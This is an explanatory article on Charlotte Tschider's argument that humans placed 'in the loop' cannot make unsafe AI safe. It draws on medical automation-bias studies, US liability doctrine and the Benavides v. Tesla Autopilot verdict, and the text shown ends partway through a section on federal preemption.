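# Charlotte Tschider's "Humans Outside the Loop" and the limits of human oversight of AI

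## What "in the loop" and "outside the loop" mean

Hospitals, carmakers and banks often have a person oversee an AI system to catch its mistakes. Lawyers and engineers call that person a "human in the loop". Charlotte Tschider argued in *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024), an article in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, that this usually doesn't work. The person rarely knows enough about the system to correct it, and often takes the legal blame for a product that someone else designed badly. In her words, "humans have become the safety in otherwise unsafe systems". She wants US law to shift scrutiny and liability to those who design, train, test and monitor the system.

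Tschider is a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, which she joined in 2020 after nearly two decades in information technology, cybersecurity, privacy and compliance, according to her faculty page, *Charlotte Tschider*. Her former employers include the medical device maker Medtronic and the retailer Target, according to an older interview, Loyola University Chicago's *Tech savvy*.

Despite that background, the article is about AI in every sector, not just medicine. Its main case is Tesla's driver-assistance software. The medical examples, such as an insulin pump, a surgical robot and a tool that reads lung scans, are short, but the article also refers to Tschider's earlier articles, which discuss medical devices at length.

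### The loop and the person in it

Tschider uses "the loop" to mean an AI system's entire decision process. The process repeats, and what people did in earlier rounds affects later ones. For example, a shop's recommendation system shows a customer a product, records whether the customer buys it, and uses the result in later recommendations. This description best fits "unlocked" AI, which keeps learning while people use it. "Locked" AI stays fixed after release, although Tschider points out that its developer will usually have a newer version learning in the background. She also describes the loop as closed because companies keep its workings confidential, so a human supervisor joins a process that outsiders can't inspect.

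Tschider borrows her definition of a human in the loop from *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by three other law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price. They define it as a person who takes part in one particular decision together with an algorithm. This is broad enough to include a doctor who chooses whether to consult an AI diagnostic tool and a commander who declines to attack a target that the software recommended. Crootof and colleagues also count supervisors as in the loop, though some writers put them in a separate category, "on the loop".

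Tschider applies the definition to two jobs. Someone who supervises an AI-enabled nuclear reactor is in the loop, because they watch while the software makes its decisions. Someone who reviews an AI system's content-monitoring decisions afterwards is not, because the decisions have already been made. A small change in procedure would put the reviewer in the loop as well, for example if a platform held every flagged post until a moderator approved its removal. Crootof and colleagues would arguably include any immediate human review that comes before a decision takes effect.

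So the person needs a chance to intervene, but not the skill, knowledge or time to do it well. Someone who approves every output without checking it still counts as in the loop. Crootof and colleagues left effectiveness out of the definition on purpose. They were surveying existing law, which they found regularly puts people into automated decisions without making sure they can do what they are there for.

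They also call their own definition misleading, because whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop. If an elevator's task is to travel to whichever floor somebody requests, no human has been in the loop since elevator operators disappeared. If the task includes calling the elevator and choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. The same ambiguity is more serious for a self-driving car. If the loop is drawn widely, the engineers who set the car's confidence thresholds, the inspectors who study its crashes and the city officials who lay out the bike lanes all help decide how it drives.

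This has legal consequences. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts "solely automated" decisions that significantly affect people. Crootof and colleagues, following Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, point out that the rule applies to the last step. An earlier automated score may nearly determine the outcome and still escape the restriction because a person signs off at the end.

### Humans outside the loop

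Tschider keeps the narrow definition of the loop and uses "humans outside the loop" for people who shape the system before a decision is made, or who examine and correct it afterwards.

Before the decision, developers choose the data and the type of model, then train and validate it. Training means giving the model examples until it produces suitable outputs. Validation means giving the trained model data it hasn't seen, to find errors and biases before release. If developers train a model on too little data, or on data from people unlike those it will serve, its outputs are likely to be unsafe or discriminatory, and in Tschider's view no human in the loop can make up for that. In one of her medical examples, a company acquires a model that was trained to diagnose breast cancer and, not understanding its limits, uses it to look for prostate cancer.

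The category includes not only data scientists but also the engineers who choose the servers, the security staff, and the outside suppliers whose components end up in the product. In one of Tschider's examples, ransomware freezes the software that controls the locks on a river, which can cause a flood. In another, a surgical robot stops working during microsurgery, and the patient may be severely injured even though a doctor is operating the tools. The doctor is fully inside the loop, but the failure comes from an infrastructure choice that other people made long before the operation.

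After the decision, people audit, monitor and inspect the system and give feedback on it. Ordinary users take part when they report what went wrong. Tschider cites ChatGPT as a partial success, since mass public use exposed its inaccuracies and gave its developer feedback to act on. But she doesn't think a feedback button is enough. She also wants internal monitoring, and testing by outsiders whose interests conflict with the company's, such as competitors.

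Whether someone is "outside" therefore depends on when they act, and the same person can be both inside and outside the loop. A radiologist who confirms an AI-generated diagnosis is in the loop. If she tells the manufacturer a week later that the tool keeps missing small tumours, she is outside it. The borrowed definition applies to one decision at a time, and her report came too late to affect the diagnosis it was about, though it may well affect the next one. Without that definition, the report could be considered part of the loop, because Tschider's loop includes feedback from earlier rounds.

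### How much the person does, and why the person is there

Humans in the loop do very different amounts of work, and Tschider sorts AI systems by how much effort they require from a person during a decision.

| Type of decision | Human effort in the loop | Tschider's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully autonomous, virtual | None | A website decides whether to grant a car loan and how much to lend, and nobody can review the decision |
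| Fully autonomous, physical | None | A wind turbine changes speed or locks its blades according to the weather |
| Supervision or monitoring | Low | A construction worker watches robots build the walls of a house and realigns them when necessary |
| Intervention | Medium | A driver overrides a self-driving truck that is heading into oncoming traffic |
| Collaboration | High | A radiologist runs a patient's lung images and other data through an AI tool, then reviews and confirms its diagnosis |

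Tschider introduces these as types that typically involve a human in the loop, but the first two have no human in the loop. Both still depend on humans outside it. Somebody designed the loan model, and somebody may inspect the turbine occasionally, though not while it makes adjustments.

The effort column is a poor guide to how hard the job is. The truck driver may have nothing to do for hours. Then the truck misreads a two-lane highway as two lanes running in the same direction, and the driver has to notice, take over and steer back, perhaps within seconds. Tschider rates this as medium effort, below the radiologist's, even though the radiologist can presumably look at the scan for as long as she likes.

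Tschider expects most from collaboration, where the human brings a special skill, as a surgeon or a pilot does. But she cautions that even an expert may lack the information needed to challenge a complex system, and is better placed than a layperson only because the expertise didn't come from the AI. Her medical example involves several people. A technician captures the images, the patient's doctor enters blood results, age and other conditions, the radiologist confirms the diagnosis, and an oncologist then uses a second AI system to plan treatment. All of them are exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without questioning it.

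Tschider gives three reasons for putting a person in the loop. First, some systems can't function without one. The diagnostic tool, for example, needs people to supply its data and act on its answer. Second, the person may be there to reduce risk, by watching a system that isn't fully trusted and stepping in when it malfunctions. Third, a company can use the person as a liability shield, whose duty to supervise lets the maker avoid paying for harm. These motives are hard to tell apart from the outside. A manufacturer that instructs truck drivers to keep their eyes on the road may be trying to prevent crashes, preparing its legal defence, or both.

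Crootof and colleagues have a longer list of nine roles, not all of which concern safety or blame. A human in a "dignitary" role decides out of respect for the person affected, and one in a "justificatory" role helps to make a decision legitimate. Tschider also borrows their category of "warm bodies" for people whose presence is mostly ceremonial.

The longer list shows a limit of Tschider's argument. Even if a reviewer at a welfare agency never caught an error in the software's decisions, an applicant might still reasonably want a human being to look at the case. Tschider objects to using people as safety devices, and that objection doesn't apply to the applicant's wish.

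### Meaningful human control

Since a rubber-stamper counts as a human in the loop, some writers want a stricter test. Crootof and colleagues mention Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser, who say a human is in the loop only if they have "some degree of meaningful influence". The debate over autonomous weapons produced a more demanding idea, meaningful human control. Campaigners want the law to require human involvement in decisions to use lethal force, but a soldier who approves every target the software recommends is also involved. Crootof argued in earlier work on weapons that systems with only nominal human involvement should count as "effectively autonomous".

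The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the phrase into a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour has to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A weapon that can't distinguish a soldier who is surrendering from one who is fighting fails this condition, because the difference matters to any commander who means to obey the laws of war.
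- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person, somewhere along the chain of design and use, who understands what it can do and can answer morally for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to be present when a decision is made, and having a human in the loop does not ensure that a system meets either one.

Tschider doesn't build on this theory, and the comparison that follows is not hers, but it is useful because it separates a person's presence from their control, a distinction the word "loop" tends to obscure.

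Crootof and colleagues give the example of a car that drives itself along a highway and hands control to the driver when it meets debris it can't identify. They report that US safety regulators found sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. The driver was in the loop for that last second, but the tracking condition failed with respect to the driver, who had every reason to avoid the obstacle but too little time for those reasons to change what the car did. Tracing the crash to the driver's takeover is also unconvincing, and it would be easier to trace it to whoever decided when the software should give up control.

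Tesla tells drivers to watch the road throughout, so the last second isn't the only one that matters, and a driver who ignored a visible hazard for much longer may be partly responsible. The example shows only that a driver who receives control at the last instant doesn't really have it.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control much more generally, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that control is relative, so one party can have it in a situation where another has lost it, and that acting at the wrong time is one way to lose it. The driver in the last second also lacks control under this definition, because the driver has a goal but can't reach it.

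Designers could have addressed this with human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines, which Crootof and colleagues point to. A carmaker that followed its best practices would assume that the driver may be tired or distracted, build in alerts, and give the driver enough time to assess the road before the handover. The driver's decision to brake or swerve could then determine what the car does, as the tracking condition requires, and the designers who made that possible would have worked outside the loop. Tracing the outcome to the driver would also require the driver to understand what the car can and can't do.

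## Can a human reviewer make an unsafe system safe?

Tschider thinks not. Her argument runs through most of the article's first two parts, and it comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Accurate AI systems tend to be too complex for their users to follow.
2. Developers keep secret much of what they could explain.
3. People accept outputs they can't check, or wrongly distrust good ones.
4. Some decisions happen too fast for a person to correct.
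5. A reviewer can't repair bad data or bad design at the moment of use.
6. So a reviewer is no substitute for safe design, and relying on one gives the developer less reason to test.

Tschider supports these claims mainly with theory and secondary sources. Medicine is a good place to test them because researchers have repeatedly given doctors AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and counted the doctors' mistakes.

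### Why Tschider expects the reviewer to fail

Tschider gives two causes of opacity, the lack of usable information about how a system decides. One is complexity. A deep neural network passes data through many layers of calculation, each of which weights and combines the previous layer's results. Extra layers help with messy problems, such as estimating from thousands of inputs whether a patient has Alzheimer's disease, but they also make it harder to say why the network gave a particular answer. Any explanation that reaches the user is a simplified approximation. The choices that make a system more accurate therefore tend to make it harder to supervise.

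The other cause is secrecy, because a company that explained its product to customers would also reveal it to competitors. But Tschider doesn't think disclosure would solve the problem, since users might not understand the details and some people might use them to game the system. She suggests that opacity may be worth its drawbacks, and cites a British study in which citizens' juries ranked accuracy above explainability for healthcare, though not in other fields.

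A person who can't see how a system works may defer to it. Tschider explains this automation bias partly by people's tendency to assume that a computer did a task correctly if they would find the task hard themselves. But what is hard for a person is a poor guide to what is hard for a computer. Most people find it much harder to multiply two six-digit numbers than to recognise a friend in a photograph, while a computer finds the multiplication easier. Others make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and expect AI to do worse than a human even when it does better.

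Human review is also harder when a system acts quickly. If software runs a nuclear reactor, the operator may have no time to work out that a decision is wrong, let alone reverse it.

The premise about design would hold even if the reviewer were calm and attentive. Tschider considers it dangerous to assume users will know everything that could go wrong with a model when its developer doesn't. She also thinks a reviewer's presence hides faults, because people would probably demand better design if they knew nobody was there to catch errors.

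Her partial exception for trained experts, such as surgeons, matters here because nearly all the participants in the medical experiments are trained experts. If doctors often miss an AI system's errors, a layperson who knows less about the task probably won't do better. Evidence that doctors catch the errors would support her exception, but it wouldn't show whether a car driver would catch them too.

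### When the AI is wrong

In one laboratory experiment, forty clinicians from twenty hospitals read 200 knee MRIs for tears of the anterior cruciate ligament. They read every scan twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI tool's diagnosis and once without, in random order. Their accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it. They still made 290 mistakes with the AI, and in 132 of these the AI was wrong and the clinician was right without it.

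The published breakdown of outcomes makes it possible to separate the scans that the AI got right from those it got wrong:

| Scans | Clinicians' accuracy alone | Clinicians' accuracy with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right (about 91% of readings) | 88% | 99% |
| AI wrong (about 9% of readings) | 77% | 67% |
| All | 87.2% | 96.4% |

Wrong advice from the AI made clinicians about ten percentage points more likely to answer wrongly. But they still answered correctly on two thirds of the scans that the AI got wrong, and clinicians using the AI did better overall than either clinicians or the AI alone.

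This exposes a gap in the argument from opacity. An orthopaedic surgeon can see that a ligament is intact without following a neural network's calculations. The user needs something else to check the output against, and here the surgeon had the scan on the screen. A risk score that combines hundreds of variables leaves a doctor with much less to check it against.

The clinicians were poor judges of how much they deferred to the tool. The researchers warned them beforehand not to rely on it when it displayed low confidence, yet it misled them most often when the displayed confidence was only 25%. All twenty clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that it had misled them. Doctors without sports medicine training were the most easily influenced by the tool and also gained the most from it, improving from 79.0% to 95.5%, while the experts improved from 96.5% to 98.2%. The setting was artificial,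 with no patients and only one injury to look for, and two of the researchers worked for a medical AI company.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and gave them a suggested rating for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3% and 45.5%.

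Experience helped, but even the best readers got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The study compared readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with correct ones, not to unaided readings, so part of the gap may come from the help that correct suggestions gave. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also high for a tool that a hospital would use, though Tschider is concerned with badly designed tools.

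AI training doesn't seem to remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each received six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group saw error-free suggestions, and the other saw suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, and those with the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the difference was 14 percentage points, and the group with correct advice scored 84.9%.

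This trial had no group without AI either. But a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals did compare wrong AI advice with no advice. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy below the level reached without AI.

### Would more information help?

The evidence is mixed on whether explaining an AI system's output helps reviewers overcome its opacity. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians in 13 US states nine descriptions of hospital patients, together with AI predictions, some of which were systematically biased. The study had 572 participants, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The biased predictions made the clinicians less accurate, and explanations of the AI's output didn't significantly offset the harm, as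 MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reported.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians who received a biased answer from a language model often kept their original diagnosis or changed it to a worse one. Reading the model's reasoning didn't help, although an explanation in ordinary prose might be expected to work better than other kinds. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 7 to nearly 7,000.

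In *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4* (2024), W. Nicholson Price of the University of Michigan, one of Crootof's co-authors, describes more encouraging work by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Chiara Farronato. Physicians who got plenty of accurate information about a model's recommendations did better than the model alone. Those who got only a little information, or plenty that was only partly accurate, did worse than the model. This suggests that explanations can help, but that poor ones may do more harm than is apparent.

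The premise about secrecy has firmer support, at least for American medical devices. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, cites a study of all 903 AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by August 2024. Fewer than a third came with results broken down by sex, and fewer than a quarter with results by age. A doctor deciding whether to trust such a tool for an 80-year-old woman may not be able to find out how well it works for patients like her. The depth of a neural network has little to do with this problem, because a developer with the test data could fix it by publishing a table that a doctor could use without understanding the algorithm.

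### When doctors and AI do better together

In the knee experiment, the human and the AI did better together than either did alone, which isn't typical. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, found that on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. People tended to improve the results when they were better than the AI to begin with, and to worsen them when they weren't.

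A trial from the same year shows how this can happen. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources, and the other half only the usual sources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had access to it missed most of the benefit it could have given them.

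Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) state their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. That conclusion is a problem for Tschider's emphasis, but not for her premise, which allows for aversion to AI as well as bias towards it. If a system is better than its reviewer, a sceptical reviewer can make the results less safe, and urging doctors to challenge the system more would be bad advice.

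Later results have been somewhat better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks. It also describes recent work in which AI training or a more collaborative workflow seemed to bring larger gains. Training may therefore help doctors benefit from good advice, although it didn't protect them from bad advice in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

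The best evidence for keeping doctors in the loop comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Results published in 2026 showed that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light between screenings with AI, compared with 1.76 without it. Such cancers are often ones that screening missed, so the reduced workload didn't lead to more missed cancers.

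No group in MASAI used AI alone, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists added to the AI. It does show that a system with human reviewers can be well tested and better than the human practice it replaces. The conditions were favourable because specialists did a narrow task they knew well, with the image in front of them and time to look at it. This is close to Tschider's exception. People outside the loop also deserve some of the credit, because they decided which mammograms needed a second reader.

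### Speed, faulty data and the reason to test

None of these experiments tests the premise about speed, because nobody had to act within seconds. The best recent support comes from software. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, produce plans and actions faster than users can meaningfully review them. Users who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention. This is a position paper, not an experiment, and it isn't about medicine.

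Mitchell and colleagues add a concern missing from Tschider's argument, that overseers may lose the skills they need for oversight. If so, the independent expertise Tschider counts on may not last. An essay in Time describes European gastroenterologists who found more polyps during colonoscopies with an AI tool but later found fewer when they worked without it.

Faulty data is harder for a reviewer to handle than a single wrong answer. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* cites Price's example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays at the hospital that developed it but failed at other hospitals. It had learned features of the first hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A doctor elsewhere might correct one odd result, but would probably need results from many patients to see the pattern, and couldn't retrain the model. The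 experiment with biased predictions also supports Tschider, because clinicians did worse with a faulty model even when they could read its explanations.

People outside the loop can reduce such errors. The researchers in the knee experiment estimated the effect of withholding the tool's diagnosis for the 16 scans on which it was most likely to mislead. The cases in which it misled a clinician would have fallen from 132 to 77, and only 3% of its useful corrections would have been lost. Total mistakes would have fallen by less, from 290 to 265. A later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), suggests that the method helps when the human outperforms the AI, but that showing every prediction is better when the AI outperforms the human.

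Experiments on doctors can't settle Tschider's claim about incentives, and she offers no data on whether companies test less when a person supervises their product. But there is a legal example that fits. Price describes 2022 FDA guidance on software that only informs a doctor's decision. If the software gives the doctor enough information to evaluate its advice, it doesn't count as a medical device, so the FDA doesn't regulate it. The doctor's assumed review replaces outside scrutiny. Price doubts that a real doctor, short of time and tired of computers, will do much more than pick the first item on the list. The FDA revised this guidance again in 2026.

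### Price on clinicians in the loop

Price (2025) argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that clinicians are poorly prepared for their part in overseeing medical AI. Some oversight is central, such as FDA review, and some is local, as when a hospital tests a product on its own patients. The rest falls to the clinician treating the patient.

He gave his reasons in an interview with the University of Michigan Law School. Many doctors don't have time to check a tool's answers. People learn to defer to a machine that is usually right, and many physicians trained before anyone taught them to look for algorithmic errors. He also points out that there may be no clinician to do the checking. A tool that can do an ophthalmologist's work is of little use in a place without one if an ophthalmologist must check every answer. *Who's really in the loop?*, an article in *The Lancet*, raises a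 similar worry about low- and middle-income countries, where clinicians often have extremely large numbers of patients.

For the near future, Price wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear, limited and separate jobs, such as explaining a result kindly to a patient or checking whether it's accurate. Clinicians would also get training and support, and someone would monitor how well the human and the AI perform together. In the longer term, he wants the FDA and medical organisations to test AI systems with as little help from clinicians as possible, and experts to audit random samples of output once the systems are in use.

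Testing a system as if no expert will be present would answer Tschider's complaint that reviewers hide bad design. Tschider imagines the reviewer absent in order to judge how safe the product itself is. Price also sees a benefit in actually doing without the reviewer, because AI that works without a specialist could bring care to people who have never had access to one. He is more pessimistic than Tschider about experts, and counts the radiologists and surgeons in her exception among the unreliable overseers. The experiments give each of them some support, since specialists resisted bad advice better than beginners did but still followed a good deal of it.

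Tschider and Price also differ somewhat on where safety comes from. Tschider writes that unsafe AI "can only be saved by better design", although she wants developers to keep monitoring it after release. Price puts more weight on the setting where people use it. When the coronavirus pandemic changed the mix of hospital patients in 2020, systems that predicted sepsis became much less accurate. A hospital can often notice such a change more easily than the developer can, but only if it has the staff to look. Many small hospitals don't, and Price acknowledges that they then rely on their clinicians.

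## How a human in the loop can shift liability away from the maker

Suppose a hospital licenses an AI tool that flags brain bleeds on CT scans. The tool misses a bleed, the radiologist agrees that the scan looks normal, and the patient goes home and suffers permanent brain damage.

The patient can sue the radiologist for malpractice. She has to show that a reasonably careful radiologist would have seen the bleed, and another radiologist can review the scan and testify about that. Nobody has to explain how the AI works. Suing the developer is much harder, for reasons Tschider explains one legal doctrine at a time. The brain-bleed case isn't hers, but her arguments apply to it.

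### The patient's claims against the developer

In a negligence claim, the patient has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. Courts haven't settled what reasonable care means for an AI developer. They also limit liability to harm the developer could have foreseen, and AI can fail in ways nobody predicted. Tschider cites the law professor Andrew Selbst, who thinks foreseeable cases "will be the exception" even when a system can be explained. That seems too pessimistic here, since missing a bleed is the most obvious way for a bleed detector to fail.

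Causation is a bigger problem, because the patient needs to know why the tool missed the bleed. Perhaps the developer trained it on too few examples of small bleeds, but only the developer has the training records. Even the developer may be unable to reconstruct how the tool reached its decision. The developer can also argue that she was sent home because of the radiologist's reading, not the tool's.

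Tschider thinks courts could ease both problems. They could treat the party with the most information, usually the developer, as the one best placed to foresee harm. They could also let a patient get past the early stages of a lawsuit by showing how the AI probably caused her injury. She would need firmer proof only after discovery, the stage when each side has to hand over evidence.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product, but US courts have usually treated software as a service. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines products as tangible goods, though it lets courts include other things sold and used in a similar way. So the same AI might count as part of a product when it comes inside a scanner, and as a service when a hospital runs it on its own computers. The FDA classifies diagnostic software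 as a medical device, but Tschider expects it often wouldn't count as a "product" in a lawsuit.

If the patient gets past that obstacle, she has to say what kind of defect the tool had. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked brake disc, and the maker is liable for it no matter how careful the maker was. A design defect is a danger in the design itself. To prove one, the patient usually has to describe a reasonable alternative design, a safer version that the developer could have built at a reasonable cost.

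AI doesn't fit this division well. Developers design, train and adjust a model in one continuous process, and an unlocked model keeps changing after release. Tschider expects manufacturing claims to fail because AI errors rarely come from the assembly of a physical part. That leaves the patient with a design claim, for which she needs an expert witness and probably some of the developer's confidential information. Some states also require the alternative design to be clearly different from the original.

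The last claim is failure to warn, under which a maker is liable if it didn't tell users about a product's risks. The developer can point to a manual that says the tool misses some bleeds and that a radiologist must read every scan. It may also argue assumption of risk, a defence against people who knew about a danger and voluntarily accepted it. Tschider considers this defence unfair to most AI users, who can't judge the risk even after reading about it, and she notes that many courts reject consent to broadly described risks. The defence fits this patient especially badly because she never saw the manual and may not know that an AI read her scan.

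### How a contract moves the loss

A contract can also make the customer pay for failing to follow the manual. In Tschider's sample clause, a factory that licenses robot software agrees to "hold harmless" the developer, which means covering its losses, if someone brings a claim because the factory didn't do what the manual required. In the hospital's version, the manual would tell the radiologist to check every scan independently. If the radiologist missed a bleed, the developer could argue that the hospital didn't carry out its duty and must pay for the result. Other clauses may cap the damages, and courts rarely strike such clauses down if they are clear and not too broad.

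Tschider uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the supervisor's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the supervisor similarly absorbs the blame for a machine's failure, which protects the company that made the machine. With a self-driving car, the supervisor may also be injured.

Tschider wants courts to stop enforcing contracts that transfer liability to an individual. They could hold that such a clause is unconscionable (too unfair to enforce) or violates public policy. She gives three reasons. First, opacity and automation bias leave the person unable to oversee the system, especially when it acts fast, so it's unfair to make them answer for overseeing it badly. Second, developers may add a human as a fail-safe without designing the system for human supervision, and she thinks liability should move only if the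 design gives that person real control. Third, a company that can pass on its losses has less reason to test and monitor its product.

These arguments are strongest for a consumer who accepts the contract, supervises the system and gets hurt. In the brain-bleed case, those roles belong to three different parties. The patient signed nothing, so a clause between the hospital and the developer generally can't take away her right to sue the developer. The clause mainly decides which of the two organisations ultimately pays. Tschider would forbid transfers of liability to "a human person rather than a sophisticated organization", so a court that adopted her rule could still enforce the clause against the hospital.

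Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and medicine, advises hospitals to negotiate liability with AI vendors in Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024). Many vendors want to sell to hospitals, often in exchange for patient data, which gives hospitals leverage that a Tesla buyer lacks. Hospitals can insist that developers accept a fair share of liability and can bargain over disclaimers that shift it to users.

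### Tesla and the distracted driver

Tschider wrote in 2024 that Tesla had defeated most lawsuits over its driver-assistance software, mainly by requiring a human to correct the car's failures. In the owner's manual, Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and never to depend on the software to choose a path, and its warranty and liability terms refer to the manual. A driver whose car had swerved into a curb lost her case in April 2023, and Tesla won another case that October over a fatal crash. Tschider thought the remaining suits were unlikely to succeed.

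In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator and was going 62 mph, although Autopilot would have held the car to 45 on that road. When he reached down for a phone he had dropped, the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it didn't brake or sound an alarm.

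Tesla asked for judgment before trial, arguing that McGee was the only cause of the crash. He had told the police that he had been looking down, and later agreed that watching the road was his job. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to a jury. She wrote that an injury can have more than one legal cause, and that the plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. The manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it elsewhere. In the three months that McGee had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and kept using Autopilot.

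The manual didn't protect Tesla at this stage either. McGee hadn't read it, which normally defeats a failure-to-warn claim in Florida. But an expert testified that the electronic manual was hard to access on the car's touchscreen, and Bloom left it to the jury to decide whether that was Tesla's fault. She considered the on-screen messages closer to instructions than warnings, because they covered holding the wheel but not the danger of letting go.

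Bloom rejected the manufacturing claim, as Tschider would have expected. The plaintiffs had suggested that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects. Bloom replied that under Florida law, such a defect has to arise in making the particular product rather than affect a whole product line.

The design claim went better than Tschider's account would suggest. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the plaintiffs proposed three safer designs:

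- software that blocks Autopilot on unsuitable roads
- a camera that checks whether the driver is watching
- automatic braking for hazards outside the lane

Proposing any of these doesn't require explaining a neural network's calculations. The brain-bleed patient could propose something similar, such as a tool that withholds its answer when it's likely to mislead, as the researchers in the knee experiment suggested. She would still need an expert, and probably the developer's test results, to show that this would have helped. Florida is also a relatively favourable place for such claims because its courts accept a test of whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Tschider says only a minority of states use this test.

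In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla has to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the verdict suggests that the "blame the driver" strategy may not work with juries. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

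Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending as of its latest entry in July 2026. In its brief, the Chamber argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that braking for hazards outside the lane could make cars stop for things that aren't there. Florida's attorney general also wants the court to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

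If the verdict stands, Tschider's prediction was too pessimistic. A driver's admission of fault doesn't necessarily protect the maker, even when the manual told him exactly what to do. But the winning plaintiffs were bystanders who hadn't agreed to Tesla's terms or promised to supervise anything, so Tesla couldn't use the contract route Tschider describes against them. McGee would have had a much weaker case if he had sued over his own injuries, because the jury put two thirds of the fault on him, and in some states a plaintiff who is more than half at fault recovers nothing.

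The plaintiffs also had unusually good evidence. The car had logged what it detected and how often McGee ignored it, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had publicly called cars with Autopilot safer than human drivers. A hospital patient may have no such record of what the AI did or what its developer promised.

### Medical devices and malpractice

The developer of a medical device may have another defence, federal preemption, which means that federal law overrides state law (Tschider, 2021, *Medical Device Artificial Intelligence*). A 1976 law bars states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from federal ones or add to them. The Supreme Court applied this rule to injury lawsuits in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). If the FDA has reviewed a device extensively, an injured patient can usually bring only a "parallel claim", which must show that the maker broke a federal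 requirement.

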